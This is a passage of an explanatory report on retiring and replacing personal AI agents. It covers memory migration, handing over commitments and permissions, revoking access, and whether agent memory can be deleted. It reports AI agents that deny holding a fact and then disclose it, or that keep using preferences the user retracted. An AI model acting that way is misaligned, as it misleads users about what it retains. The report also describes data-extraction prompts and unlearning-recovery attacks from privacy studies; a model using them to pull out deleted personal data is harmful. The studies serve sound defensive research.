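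Xu and colleagues describe MemoRepair, another 2026 system. When a source becomes invalid, MemoRepair withdraws everything derived from it, then rebuilds what it withdrew. This assumes a complete record of where each memory came from, which few exports offer today. The MemShift results also come from tidy records and one-sentence definitions. Real people's idea of a close friend is vaguer and may not give a program an exact rule to apply.

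### Preferences held as text

Learned preferences raise a further problem, because people change their minds and make exceptions. In *HabitusMem*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write each preference as a record with four parts: the claim, the evidence for it, the situations where it applies, and its status. A preference can be active, superseded by a newer one, or retracted because the user asked the assistant to stop using it. With these records, the assistant doesn't treat an order for oat milk "for this delivery only" as a permanent preference.

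Marking a memory as retracted can be more useful than deleting it. One test user asked the agent to forget a preference for modernist over colonial architecture, then asked for buildings to study before a renovation. Three of the four possible replies worked the preference back in, each in different words. The agent avoided them because its memory still described the preference and marked it as retracted. If the record had been deleted, the agent would have had no way to recognize the paraphrases. The drawback is that the memory still contains what the user asked the agent to forget.

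But the agent often ignored the label. In a separate set of ten constructed cases, the memory recorded every retraction, yet an agent running on a large Qwen model answered only one of the ten questions correctly. An agent running on a DeepSeek model with the same memories answered two. Both answered nine out of ten correctly when the questions involved superseded preferences. Ten cases are too few to give a precise failure rate, but they show that a successor can inherit a clear instruction to stop using something and use it anyway.

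On the larger benchmark, PersonaMem-v2, the full records improved accuracy over plain bullet points by 1.3 points with Qwen and 1.9 with DeepSeek, a modest gain for much more structure. That structure may matter more at a handover, when the new agent has no other way to tell an old exception from a standing rule.

HabitusMem also complicates migration because it keeps no permanent set of records. For each new request, it rereads the raw history and writes only the records relevant to that request. Copying those records later would therefore transfer only the few that were relevant to an earlier request. A full migration would need the raw history, and probably the model that writes the records.

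### Preferences held in parameters

A phone can also learn preferences by training an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that adjusts a base model. Phone platforms already load adapters from vendors and app developers, and researchers have recently trained personal ones on phones. A personal adapter might learn how a user tags films or titles notes. Nobody can read the preferences out of such an adapter, and it normally works with only one version of one base model.

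A layer of the base model multiplies its input by a large grid of numbers, *W*. LoRA, the most common kind of adapter, leaves *W* unchanged and adds the product of two thin grids, *B* and *A*, so the layer uses *W* + *BA*. If *W* is 2,000 by 2,000, it holds 4 million numbers, while a 2,000 by 16 *B* and a 16 by 2,000 *A* together hold only 64,000. Training chooses those 64,000 numbers to correct one particular *W*. The same corrections can have a different effect on another *W*, and if the new layer has a different shape, the software cannot add them at all.

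*Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports that an adapter made for Qwen3-1.7B does not fit its successor, Qwen3.5-2B. The new model has 24 layers instead of 28, three-quarters of its attention layers are of a different type, and its vocabulary is 63% larger. Even when an updated model kept the same structure and the old adapter loaded normally, accuracy fell by 7.2 points, and 23% of previously correct answers became wrong. *ReLoRA* (2026) also reports that how well an old adapter can be reused depends on how the base model has changed.

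Researchers have tried two main ways around this. One is to convert the adapter's numbers mathematically. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) aligns the internal structure of two models and projects the old adapter into the new one without training data, and reports good results across the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Chen and colleagues had much less success with a different conversion method, LoRASuite, on an upgrade of Microsoft's Phi model. With the converted adapter, the new model scored 8.9% on film tagging, compared with 26.3% with no adapter. They had to write their own version of LoRASuite for this pair of models, so its inventors might have done better.

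The other approach uses the old model as a teacher. Trans-LoRA, an early version from 2024, generated artificial examples, collected the old model's answers to them and trained a new adapter on those answers, so it did not need the original training data. Later methods chose the examples differently. Heirloom applies the idea to one person's preferences on a phone.

1. The phone collects inputs from the user's past, such as film descriptions, without the tags the user chose. If it has kept none, it can use public examples or ask the new model to invent some.
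2. The old personal model processes each input. For a film, it gives a probability for each of 15 tags, and the phone saves these.
3. The phone unloads the old model, since both may not fit in memory together.
4. It trains a new adapter until the new model's probabilities come close to the saved ones.

Saving all 15 probabilities preserves more information than saving only the top tag. If a user wavers between "dark comedy" and "violence," the new model learns that too. Using only the top tag lowered accuracy by 1.8 to 3.3 points. The table gives average accuracy for 19 users from a public film-tagging dataset.

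| Version | Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B | Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old personal model | 54.3% | 58.9% | 57.0% |
| New model with the vendor's general adapter | 38.9% | 46.7% | 43.3% |
| Heirloom with the user's past inputs | 56.2% | 59.5% | 56.7% |
| Heirloom with public examples only | 53.8% | 58.0% | 55.1% |
| Retraining on the user's past inputs and tags | 56.7% | 61.2% | 57.2% |

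Starting again with the vendor's adapter lowered accuracy by 12 to 15 points, and Heirloom recovered essentially all of that. To find the source of the gain, the researchers repeated the process with an old model that had never learned the user's tastes. The result was 11 to 15 points less accurate than the old personal model, so most of the gain came from that model's knowledge of the user's tastes. Much of the personalization survived even when the transfer used only public examples. Choosing examples with a filter adapted from Trans-LoRA made little difference.

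On a recent phone, moving to the 4-billion-parameter model took 38 minutes and a fifth of the battery, so it could be done overnight. Writing headlines in the user's style was harder to transfer than choosing tags, and retraining on the user's own headlines gave better results. Chen and colleagues tested only single upgrades, so they don't show whether preferences would fade over several upgrades, with each new model learning from a copy.

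The method works only while the old model still runs. A phone maker can keep the old version for one more night to train the new one, but a user whose cloud provider has shut a model down can no longer train a successor from it, and an adapter file saved from the old model would be of little use. If an agent's preferences are stored in its parameters, the successor has to be trained before the old model is retired.

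### Why the same memory can produce a different manner

Moving an agent's memory leaves behind the old model's parameters, which shaped how it spoke. A note may record that the user likes short answers, but the new model's training determines how short and warm its answers are and whether it jokes. Most notes describe the user and rarely describe how the old agent spoke. Even if someone added a description of its tone or some old replies to imitate, the new model would interpret these in its own way.

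The available experiments measure correct answers, so they support this point only indirectly. In one HabitusMem test, a preference applied only when the user was with a partner, and the questions were about times when the user was alone. Given identical records, the Qwen agent answered all ten questions correctly and the DeepSeek agent only two. In an experiment by Xu and colleagues, only about 16% of the definition-based items in one memory were right after some records had changed, and Qwen3.5-9B answered about the same share correctly. Claude Sonnet 5.5, reading the same memory, got 25.5% right because it recalculated overdue tasks and active projects from the records quoted in the notes.

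Good average accuracy can hide changes of this kind. After Heirloom's successful film-tagging transfers, the new model missed 13% to 15% of the items that the old one had got right, but offset these errors with correct answers on items the old one had missed. A user who relied on the lost answers would notice. With a companion, small differences in judgment and phrasing appear in every conversation, which helps explain why some people feel that a migrated companion is someone else.

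## What happens to unfinished tasks, promises and permissions?

In June 2026 OpenAI withdrew Pulse, a ChatGPT feature that researched topics based on a user's past chats and delivered a summary the next day. *OpenAI expands ChatGPT scheduled tasks with new hub* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Pro subscribers kept access for 14 days. After that, anyone who wanted a similar daily update had to schedule it themselves. Withdrawing Pulse didn't remove users' chats and memories, so ChatGPT could still draw on them for the new briefings.

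Missing a news summary when an agent is retired matters little, but the same interruption could lose someone a refund or break a promise to a neighbor. For unfinished work to continue, a successor needs notes about it, and someone must be obliged, able and authorized to do it. A successor that takes on a refund claim won't see the store's reply without access to the user's inbox, and it can't answer if it only has permission to read mail.

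### A formal account of commitments

Computer scientists studied this problem long before ChatGPT, because programs that trade or schedule on people's behalf need to keep track of who owes what. Munindar Singh set out an influential account in *An Ontology for Commitments in Multiagent Systems* (1999) and developed it with colleagues over the following years. In its later form, a commitment has four parts:

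C(debtor, creditor, condition, outcome)

The debtor is committed to the creditor to bring about the outcome if the condition becomes true. For example, a user named Maria has asked a store to match a lower price on a TV:

C(store, Maria, the claim meets the store's price-match policy, the store refunds $300)

The store owes nothing until the condition is met. If the claim qualifies, the store fulfills the commitment by paying the $300 and violates it by failing to pay.

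Maria's assistant wrote the claim, but it doesn't appear in this commitment. It has a separate one to Maria:

C(assistant, Maria, the store replies, the assistant answers and follows up)

Retiring an assistant doesn't change a store's commitment, but it leaves nobody following up on it. Treating the commitment and the follow-up separately makes it easier to see what a handover has to change.

Singh defines six operations on commitments. The first three columns of the table follow his model, and the last adds the usual rules of contract law, which vary by country.

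| Operation | Effect | Who performs it | Who must consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create | A debtor takes on a commitment | The debtor | The debtor; for a contract, the creditor too |
| Discharge | The debtor brings about the outcome, which ends the commitment | The debtor | Nobody else |
| Cancel | The debtor withdraws without performing | The debtor | The creditor, if the promise is binding; otherwise the debtor may owe compensation |
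| Release | The creditor frees the debtor | The creditor | The creditor |
| Delegate | A new debtor takes over | The old debtor | The new debtor; also the creditor, if the old debtor is to be free of responsibility |
| Assign | A new creditor takes over | The old creditor | Usually only the old creditor, but the debtor needs to know whom to pay or serve |

Delegation is the easiest operation to get wrong, because giving a task to a new assistant doesn't by itself end the responsibility of whoever made the promise. If Maria promises to water a friend's plants and asks her brother to do it, the friend can still blame her if the plants die. Maria is free of the promise only if the friend agrees to rely on her brother instead.

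In law, the party bound by an assistant's commitments is usually a person or a company. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US agency law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. US laws on electronic transactions also let programs form contracts that bind the people they act for. If an assistant orders groceries as Maria instructed, Maria owes the money even after the assistant is switched off. Calling the assistant a debtor means only that it has a job to do, and Maria is still responsible to outsiders if it doesn't do that job.

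The formal account works best when promises are explicit, and many aren't. "I'll see what I can do about Thursday" may be a commitment or just politeness. The two sides can also hold different records. A store may close a claim while Maria's assistant still lists it as open because the store's message went to a spam folder. Amit Chopra and Singh studied how to prevent such mismatches in a 2009 paper on aligning commitments, but their methods require every party's software to follow shared rules. A neighbor with a phone doesn't run such software, so a person has to ask the neighbor directly.

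### One retirement, worked through

Suppose Maria's assistant retires at noon on May 15 and a successor from another company takes over some of its work. Five things are unfinished:

| Item | Operation | Responsible afterward | Proof of completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly grocery order, next due May 17 | Delegate to the successor, with Maria's consent | The successor places the order; Maria pays | The store's confirmation of a single order on May 17 |
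| $300 refund claim, awaiting the store's reply | Maria releases the assistant from following up | Maria | The store confirms the claim number and her email address; later, the refund reaches her card |
| Reminder to her neighbor Sam on May 20 to move his car | Delegate to Maria, with Sam's agreement | Maria | Sam's reply and an entry in her calendar; later, the reminder she sends |
| Meeting with a builder, who hasn't answered two proposed times | Cancel both offers and create new ones from Maria's address | Maria | The builder's acceptance and one calendar entry |
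| Authority to spend $200 a month, with $130 used in May | None, since this is a permission; Maria revokes it and grants a new one | The successor, up to $70 until May 31 | The payment service shows the old authority as ended and the new limit as active |

Maria is handling the refund claim herself rather than delegating it to the successor. It needs only one more exchange with the store, which is less work than giving a new assistant access to her inbox. The store has owed the refund to her all along, so nobody has to assign the claim. She only has to change where the store sends its reply. She would be assigning the claim if she gave the TV to her brother and asked the store to pay him.

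The reminder requires a message to Sam because it was promised to him. Copying it into Maria's calendar without telling him would probably work, but he may be expecting a text from the assistant's number and ignore one from another number. If Sam says he no longer needs the reminder, he releases both Maria and the assistant from the promise.

A half-negotiated meeting looks like the least binding item, but it can cause trouble. Each proposed time is a conditional commitment:

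C(Maria, the builder, the builder accepts Tuesday at 10, Maria is at home)

If the assistant simply disappears, that offer remains open. The builder may accept it on Monday night in an email nobody reads and arrive on Tuesday to find the house empty. Withdrawing open offers prevents this.

Maria should first block new purchases, then revoke the old assistant's spending authority once the last charge has settled. Grocers often charge the final amount at delivery, after any substitutions, so revoking the authority too early could make the last payment fail. The successor gets $70 for the rest of May because a fresh $200 would let the two assistants spend $330 in one month.

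Only one of the two assistants should be responsible for an item at any time. If both place the grocery order on May 17, Maria gets two deliveries, and if each leaves it to the other, she gets none. A short overlap is useful for checking that the successor can do the job, as long as the successor only prepares orders, without placing them, until noon on May 15.

All of this depends on a complete list. Maria can ask the old assistant for one, but it may omit a promise that it never recorded as a task. She should also search the messages it sent in the past few months, look through her calendar, and check her card statement for recurring charges. This takes time, which is a good reason for developers to have agents record each promise when they make it.

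### What ChatGPT, dots and Muse do

A dot's user can see much of this list in the app. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a profile that shows what the dot is working on, what it is monitoring and what it has finished. Users can remove tasks they no longer need. Removing an apartment search ends the dot's work on it, but a landlord who has already received an inquiry may still be waiting for a reply, so the user should write to them.

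Users also define what a dot may do without asking and can set preferences in Custom Rules, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). These rules are worth copying before the dot retires because they govern how it uses its permissions. A successor without them might have access to the same inbox but lack the instruction never to write to the user's employer.

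ChatGPT's scheduled tasks are simpler standing instructions, such as a reminder, a regular report or a watch for changes. According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, deleting a chat pauses any scheduled task associated with it, and archiving the chat can also pause the task. Someone clearing out old conversations could stop a reminder they still wanted. Tasks may also pause when they are inactive or when an action requires approval.

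Other actions also leave more in place than a user might expect. The table draws on those instructions, OpenAI's *Removing a payment method* and *How to delete your account*, and, for contrast, Mistral AI's *What happens to my Agents if I cancel my subscription?*, which covers the French company's assistant, le Chat.

| What the user does | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the chat behind a scheduled task | The task, which pauses | Any shared link to the task |
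| Deletes a scheduled task | The task | The chat |
| Deletes a shared link to a task | Other people's access through the link | The original task and any copies people have already made |
| Removes the card that pays for ChatGPT | Use of that card for billing | The subscription |
| Deletes an OpenAI account | Access to ChatGPT and other OpenAI services through that account | A subscription billed by Apple or Google |
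| Cancels a paid le Chat plan | The paid plan | The user's agents, including for people they were shared with |

Deleting a ChatGPT account can also affect access to other companies' products. Since September 2026, people have been able to sign in to participating products with a ChatGPT account, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. Anyone who relies on this should set up another way to sign in before deleting the account.

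Someone who cancels a paid ChatGPT plan may have more scheduled tasks than the free plan allows. Pro subscribers can have 15 active tasks, Plus subscribers five and free users three, and free users can't create tasks that respond to events such as a new email. OpenAI's instructions for scheduled tasks don't cover what happens to the extra ones when someone moves to a cheaper plan. A Pro user with 12 tasks should choose three to keep before cancelling and save the instructions for the rest.

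The usual data export omits scheduled tasks. The archive may contain the conversation in which someone asked for a monthly check on their internet bill, but a successor agent would have to find that request among years of chats and then set up the check again.

In ChatGPT, the closest thing to a handover tool for tasks is the sharing feature. A shared link includes the task's title, instructions, schedule and original time zone, but not the creator's saved memories, attached files, earlier results or app credentials. The recipient creates a separate copy, which runs with their own permissions. In Singh's terms, this creates a new commitment and leaves the old one in place. If someone uses a link to move a task to their second account, they still have to delete the original, or both will run.

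Leaving out the credentials is sensible, since a link that included inbox access would give that access to anyone who received it. But the copy may not work at first. A shared task that responds to Gmail messages, for example, needs the recipient's own Gmail connection. Personal task links also can't move work into a Business or Enterprise workspace, whose members can view the task but not schedule it.

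A user's task list may include tasks they never requested. For example, connecting a bank account to ChatGPT's finance feature may automatically create a weekly update. Users can easily forget such a task when they close an account, though no one else is waiting for this update.

Meta's Muse can create obligations that are harder to trace. It can order groceries online or call customer service on a user's behalf, according to ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026). A phone call may leave the user with no message to search for later. Before leaving Muse, a user should write down which companies it has called, any reference numbers, and what each side agreed to do. The company may have recorded the call, but the user will need enough detail to ask for the recording.

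### Purchases and spending limits

A retiring dot currently has less authority to spend money than the assistant in Maria's example. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, explains that Wallet gives the dot a payment token in place of the user's card details. The user reviews the items and total, selects a card, and approves the purchase with a check such as a fingerprint scan, so a dot can't use Wallet to keep buying groceries once the user stops approving orders.

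A subscription that a dot helped set up can continue after the dot is retired because the shop repeats the charge, so the user has to cancel it with the shop. Refunds on earlier purchases are less of a worry, since OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says that existing card protections still apply to eligible disputes. However, the order number and the messages to the seller may be in the dot's history, so it makes sense to save them before retiring it.

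Agents may not always need approval for each purchase. Steele reports that OpenAI wants to gradually give agents more control, and Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) describes plans for agents to buy things without a manual checkout each time. Users would set spending caps, choose approved merchants and specify which purchases need their consent. Standing permission is more convenient, but someone has to remember to end it.

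Visa's design should make that easier. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* describes giving each agent its own card credential. Maria could then end the old assistant's authority without replacing her card or interrupting the new assistant. She would still have to tell the new assistant how much of the month's budget was left, unless the payment service applied a single cap to all her agents.

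### Why access can outlive the agent

Many assistants reach email, calendars and files through OAuth, a standard way to grant limited access without sharing a password. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* describes its use in ChatGPT's Enterprise apps. A typical connection works like this:

1. The user signs in to the mail service and approves the access the assistant has requested.
2. The mail service issues an access token, often valid for about an hour, and usually a refresh token that lasts much longer.
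3. When the access token expires, the assistant's provider presents the refresh token and receives a new access token. The user doesn't need to be present.
4. To end the connection, the user or the provider tells the mail service to revoke it. The service then rejects the refresh token.

The third step lets an assistant work overnight, but it also means the connection can last for months after the user has stopped thinking about it. Deleting the app from a phone doesn't affect tokens on the provider's servers. If the provider deletes its copy of a token without revoking it, any other copy, perhaps in a backup, still works.

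Revocation can also take time, because some services check only an access token's digital signature and expiry time, without looking it up in a central list. If Maria revokes access at noon, a one-hour token issued just before then might work until almost one o'clock. A 2013 internet standard, *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, defines the request an app sends to cancel a token. It recommends that cancelling a refresh token also cancel the access tokens that came from it, if the service supports this. Maria should disconnect the assistant in its own settings, then check the mail service's list of connected apps.

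Website logins need a different check. In ChatGPT's agent mode, users can sign in to websites themselves through a remote browser. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, as of June 2026, these logins persist between sessions until the user signs out and clears the saved cookies, the small files that keep a browser signed in. Because the user signed in with their own password, a website may list this browser under the user's devices, not connected apps. Signing out of all devices usually ends these sessions.

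Keverenge reports that dots can, with permission, fill in logins saved in 1Password or ChatGPT's Password Manager, so a user retiring a dot should also remove its access there. People who run open-source agents at home may have API keys (long codes that let a program use an outside service) in a file on an old laptop. Many of these keys have no expiry date, and erasing the file doesn't cancel them.

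In ChatGPT, these controls are spread across several places. OpenAI's *ChatGPT* help index lists separate articles on managing a dot's tasks, saved cards in Wallet, and connected app accounts. A single retirement page that listed every task, card, login and connection would spare users from having to find each one themselves. It would also have to warn them if an unfinished task still needed the access they were about to revoke.

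### People who think the agent still works for you

Revoking an agent's token stops it from acting, but other people may still believe it has authority. Agency law has long dealt with this problem in human agents. When a business dismisses its buyer, the buyer loses actual authority, but longtime suppliers may not know. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, apparent authority lasts as long as a supplier can reasonably believe, based on the business's conduct, that the buyer still acts for it. The business may therefore have to pay for an order the buyer places after being dismissed.

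The same thing could happen with software. Suppose Maria's assistant has ordered lunch from a caterer every Friday, and she has always paid. After the assistant is retired, an old automated job emails another order. The caterer has no reason to doubt it and starts cooking. Since the *Restatement* doesn't treat programs as agents, a court might ask instead whether the order counts as Maria's own act. Courts haven't settled how these rules apply to AI agents, but on either theory Maria would be in a stronger position if she had already told the caterer that the assistant was retired.

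Outsiders will soon have more ways to deal with dots directly. The text-messaging feature OpenAI introduced in October 2026 lets a dot exchange texts only with its own user, according to OpenAI's release notes. But dots will also get email addresses, and Keverenge says users will be able to copy a dot into a thread to find a meeting time that suits everyone. People on such threads may keep using the address long after the dot is retired. An automatic reply or forwarding to the user would prevent lost messages, at least for a few months.

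A useful notice gives the assistant's name and address, the date its authority ends, and the name of the person or agent taking over. It should also list any open orders or claims by number. "I've changed assistants" is too vague, because a caterer can't tell from it whether to expect Friday's order. The notice should come from an address the recipient already associates with the user, since anyone could write to a supplier and claim that a customer's assistant had changed.

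### How organizations retire agents

When employees leave, companies routinely collect their laptops, close their accounts and reassign their work. Far fewer do the same for AI agents. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry nonprofit, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026 and found that only 21% had formal processes for decommissioning agents. It warns of "retirement debt," meaning permissions and credentials that remain active after an agent's intended use has ended.

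In the same survey, 68% of respondents said they were highly confident that they could see their organization's agents, yet 82% had discovered previously unknown ones in the past year. The Cloud Security Alliance's headline that 82% "have" unknown agents overstates this result, because some organizations may have dealt with the agents they found. Token Security, which sells tools for controlling AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The results also don't show how many of the reported security incidents involved retired agents. They are still decent evidence that many workplaces lack a procedure for retiring agents, but they don't show how many households have forgotten connections.

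Official US guidance recommends such a procedure but leaves the details to each organization. The voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, calls for an inventory of AI systems and for processes to phase them out safely without adding risk. NIST's accompanying playbook suggests considering what other systems depend on the one being retired, how to move to its replacement, and which records the law requires the organization to keep. It also advises against deleting a system hastily, because investigators may need it later. The framework was written before always-on personal agents became common, so it gives no instructions for handling a meeting that an agent is still arranging or a promise it has made to a customer.

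For an agent that has handled a company's supplier orders, a procedure could have five steps:

1. Inventory its tasks, promises, credentials and contacts, and name an employee who is responsible for the retirement.
2. Redirect each open item to a person or successor who has accepted it, and tell the suppliers whom to contact.
3. Revoke its tokens, keys, saved logins and payment authority once the work that depends on them has moved.
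4. Retain the records needed to settle disputes over its orders, subject to any duty to erase personal data.
5. Verify that the old credentials no longer work and that each new owner has completed at least one task.

An organization that suspects an agent has been compromised should revoke its access first and accept some missed tasks. In an ordinary retirement, it is better to redirect work before revoking access, because an agent that can't reach its inbox can't finish or explain its open tasks.

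It is hard to verify that a retired agent has stopped running if it used an employee's login, because the logs show the employee's name for both the agent's actions and the person's. In Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 68% of organizations could not clearly tell agents' actions from people's. Giving each agent its own account avoids this, since any activity on that account after the retirement date is a sign that something is still running.

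The monitoring also has to last long enough to cover the agent's least frequent task. A week is too short if that task was a monthly payment, and for an annual insurance renewal the organization may need to schedule a check for the following year.

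## Can a retired agent's memory be fully deleted?

A user can delete most of what a cloud agent shows them, but can't confirm that every copy is gone. Some copies are hard even for the provider to remove. Suppose Maria gave ChatGPT her home address so it could arrange the builder's visit. A year later, the address could be stored in nine places. The table is based on OpenAI's memory instructions and its *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*.

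| Where the address is | What Maria can do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Chats, including archived ones | Delete each chat | A copy for up to 30 days, or longer if OpenAI needs it for security or legal reasons or has already separated it from her account |
| Saved memory | Delete it in the memory settings | Mentions in past chats |
| Memory summary | Delete the item, or choose "Delete and turn off memory" | The chats it came from |
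| Search index | Nothing directly | Possibly an embedding on the provider's disks |
| Uploaded lease | Delete it from Library or Space, and from any project or custom assistant | A copy for up to 30 days |
| Connected Gmail account | Delete the email in Gmail and disconnect the app | Chats that already used the email |
| Logs | Nothing directly | Records of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days |
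| Backups | Nothing directly | In Enterprise accounts, library files for up to 30 additional days |
| Trained parameters | Turn off model training for later chats | Anything a model has already learned |

Maria would have to find every chat that mentions the address, including those where only ChatGPT mentioned it. In an example from *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026), a user deletes the two messages that state their location, but two later messages still reveal it. If Maria is moving to a new agent, she should finish the move before deleting the chats, because the new agent may need the raw chat history to repair faulty notes.

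Deleting a memory from a search index may not erase it, because many databases only hide deleted entries. Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Vectors*, put 5,000 Wikipedia texts into ChromaDB, a popular open-source database, and deleted 500 of them. The database no longer returned the deleted entries, but they could still read all 500 embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the texts) from its files. A program that turns embeddings back into text then recovered 46% of the place names and 26% of the people's names from a set of 98 biographies. It did very badly on real hospital notes, so the risk depends on the kind of text. An attacker would also need the raw files or a backup. The tests covered three open-source products and don't show how OpenAI stores its index.

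Deleting a memory can create a new copy of it. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) found in *Forget the Lineage* that mem0, an open-source memory program, writes the old text into a history table when it deletes a memory.

### Deleting the copies an agent wrote

An agent's own notes are the copies that users are most likely to miss. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, measured how useful and how exposed such notes are. They planted random codes, such as XQ7-VIOLET-3829, in 500 chat histories and calculated two scores:

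Personalization Recall = questions answered correctly ÷ questions that depend on remembered facts

Adversarial Extraction Rate = planted codes the agent revealed ÷ codes planted

A good memory scores high on recall and low on extraction. To extract the codes, the researchers asked the agent for them directly, asked what it remembered about the user, and posed as developers requesting a data dump. When the Gemma 3 12B model used the full conversations, recall was 57% and extraction was 73%. With short lists of key facts instead, recall fell only to 52%, while extraction fell to 29%. Storing less therefore protected most of the codes without a deletion request.

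The team then tried five ways of handling a deletion request on 50 histories and attempted to extract the codes again. These are the results when the agent kept lists of key facts:

| Method | What happens to the code | Codes still recoverable, Gemma 3 12B | Codes still recoverable, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | It stays everywhere | 21% | 20% |
| Original only | The system removes it from the conversation text | 21% | 22% |
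| Original and new summary | The system also rewrites the notes from the cleaned text | 0% | 0% |
| Full purge | The system removes it from every copy and recomputes the embeddings | 0% | 0% |
| Redaction | The system replaces it with a marker in every copy | 0% | 0% |

Deleting only the original made no measurable difference, because every code that had reached the notes was still there. All three methods that also changed the notes reduced recovery to zero. But the researchers counted a code as recovered only if the agent repeated it exactly, so this result is less reassuring for ordinary facts, which can be reworded. An agent could lose the text of Maria's address and still have a note that she lives above the bakery on the market square.

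*MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a deleted secret could be inferred from the clues left behind. The researchers wrote 456 secrets into long conversations, along with ordinary messages that revealed each secret only in combination. After deleting the message that stated a secret, they first asked about it while letting the assistant search its own memory, as it would for a user. They then asked again after giving the same model all the surviving clues.

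In a simple system that stores every message, deleting the statement cut the assistant's correct answers from over 90% to between 57% and 60%, depending on the model. When given the clues directly, the model still worked out 96% to 99% of the secrets. After the researchers had the model choose ten more messages to delete, the assistant answered only 8% to 11% of the questions correctly, but the remaining clues still revealed 41% to 46% of the secrets. Removing the right five messages would have been enough to hide the secret in every case. The researchers built a trail of clues for every secret, so these percentages don't apply to facts that someone mentions once and never refers to again. Messages about deliveries, repairs and directions do tend to contain clues to a home address.

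### Asking an agent to forget

Many people will simply tell the agent to forget something. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, tested six memory systems for agents, using 50 invented conversations with 135 requests to forget. Each request covered a single fact, a whole subject (such as everything medical) or a period of time. Each conversation had a second version with small talk in place of the requests, so the researchers could tell whether a system had forgotten a fact or had never stored it.

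To pass, a system had to:

- have stored the fact in the version without the request;
- report that the fact was unavailable after the request, or give the new value if the user had asked to replace it;
- keep the old value secret under five kinds of trick question;
- learn a new fact of the same type later, except after a replacement;
- still answer three questions about unrelated facts.

No system passed more than two of the 135 deletion requests (1.5%), and most passed none. One wrong answer about an unrelated fact fails a request, so the figure doesn't mean that 98.5% of the facts remained. Scores on the separate parts of the test were also low, and no system resisted more than 36% of the trick questions. With GPT-5.6-Luna as its model, mem0 correctly treated only 8.5% of the facts as forgotten. Its wrong answers usually repeated the facts word for word.

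The failures had different causes. The simplest system can't delete anything, so it stored "forget my address" as one more message. Another system compresses messages into notes once and never edits them. LangMem did delete, but when it ran on GPT-5.6-Luna it removed too much, including a street address nobody had asked it to forget. When the DeepSeek model was given the whole conversation and no separate memory, it often answered "I don't have that information" to questions about unrelated facts. A user who got that reply would think the deletion had worked, although the model still had the full text.

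Requests to replace a fact looked the most successful. With the two stronger models, every system gave the new value at least 62% of the time, but trick questions often produced the old one. If someone moves house and tells the agent their new address, the agent may still have the old one.

### What commercial agents reveal after deletion

Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *ForgetMeNot*, tested the deletion controls of five products already in use. In June and July 2026 they created accounts for two invented people, each with 83 personal details unusual enough that lucky guesses were unlikely. They revealed these details in chats, using ordinary conversation in some accounts and pasting in documents that contained phrases such as "remember this" in others. They then deleted all chats and saved memories, waited 48 hours, and asked for each detail.

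| Agent | Direct questions, after ordinary chats | Direct questions, after pasted documents | Average, including indirect questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 26.7% | 28.3% | 17.8% |
| Replika | 13.4% | 17.8% | 15.4% |
| Copilot | 23.8% | 1.9% | 10.4% |
| Gemini | 0.0% | 7.9% | 3.7% |
| Claude | 0.6% | 5.0% | 2.1% |

Each percentage is the share of answers that disclosed the detail. After complete deletion, ChatGPT revealed health conditions, drug use and a break with the person's parents.

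These results show that an agent can still use what it learned in a chat after the chat disappears from the user's screen. They don't show that the companies kept the data permanently. OpenAI allows itself 30 days to delete chats, so its deletions may not have finished when the researchers checked after two days. The researchers used free accounts and only two invented people. Copilot's results also varied widely, which suggests that some deletions had failed or hadn't finished, though the researchers couldn't determine which.

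An agent's denial that it remembers something is also weak evidence that the memory is gone. In one test, researchers deleted the chats but kept the saved memory. When asked for a birth date, Copilot said it had none stored, but it disclosed the date in response to a different prompt. Memory pages can also omit details that an agent remembers. After ordinary chats, direct questions revealed, on average, 21 percentage points more of the 83 details than the pages displayed. Gemini's and Copilot's pages displayed none of them.

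### Why trained parameters are harder to clean

If OpenAI has used Maria's chats for training, whatever the model learned from them is part of parameters that all users share, so the company can't delete her address as a separate entry. A single mention of an address may leave no recoverable trace, but the company can't easily prove that. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without her data, which is too expensive to do for each request. A personal adapter on her phone is much simpler to remove, because she can delete the whole file.

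Machine unlearning aims to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen the data, without retraining it. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested five methods on invented people's birth years, blood types, postcodes and social insurance numbers. Three of the methods lower the probability of the correct answer. After one of these three was applied, the model answered postcode questions with nonsense and seemed to have forgotten the postcodes completely.

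The researchers then looked at the probabilities the model assigned to each letter or digit and chose the least likely one at each position. This recovered about 97% of the characters in the postcodes. The deletion method had pushed the correct characters to the bottom of the ranking, where anyone who knew to look could find them. The same technique revealed nothing useful in a model retrained without the data.

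A different method trained the model to answer "I don't know." When the researchers restricted its choices to possible years, it gave birth years that were almost always correct or very close. A fifth method, called NPO, resisted these simple attacks better, but a wider search still found traces of the postcodes. The test included only five people's postcodes. The attacks also need access to the model's probabilities, so a ChatGPT user couldn't run them, but someone who obtained the model's files could.

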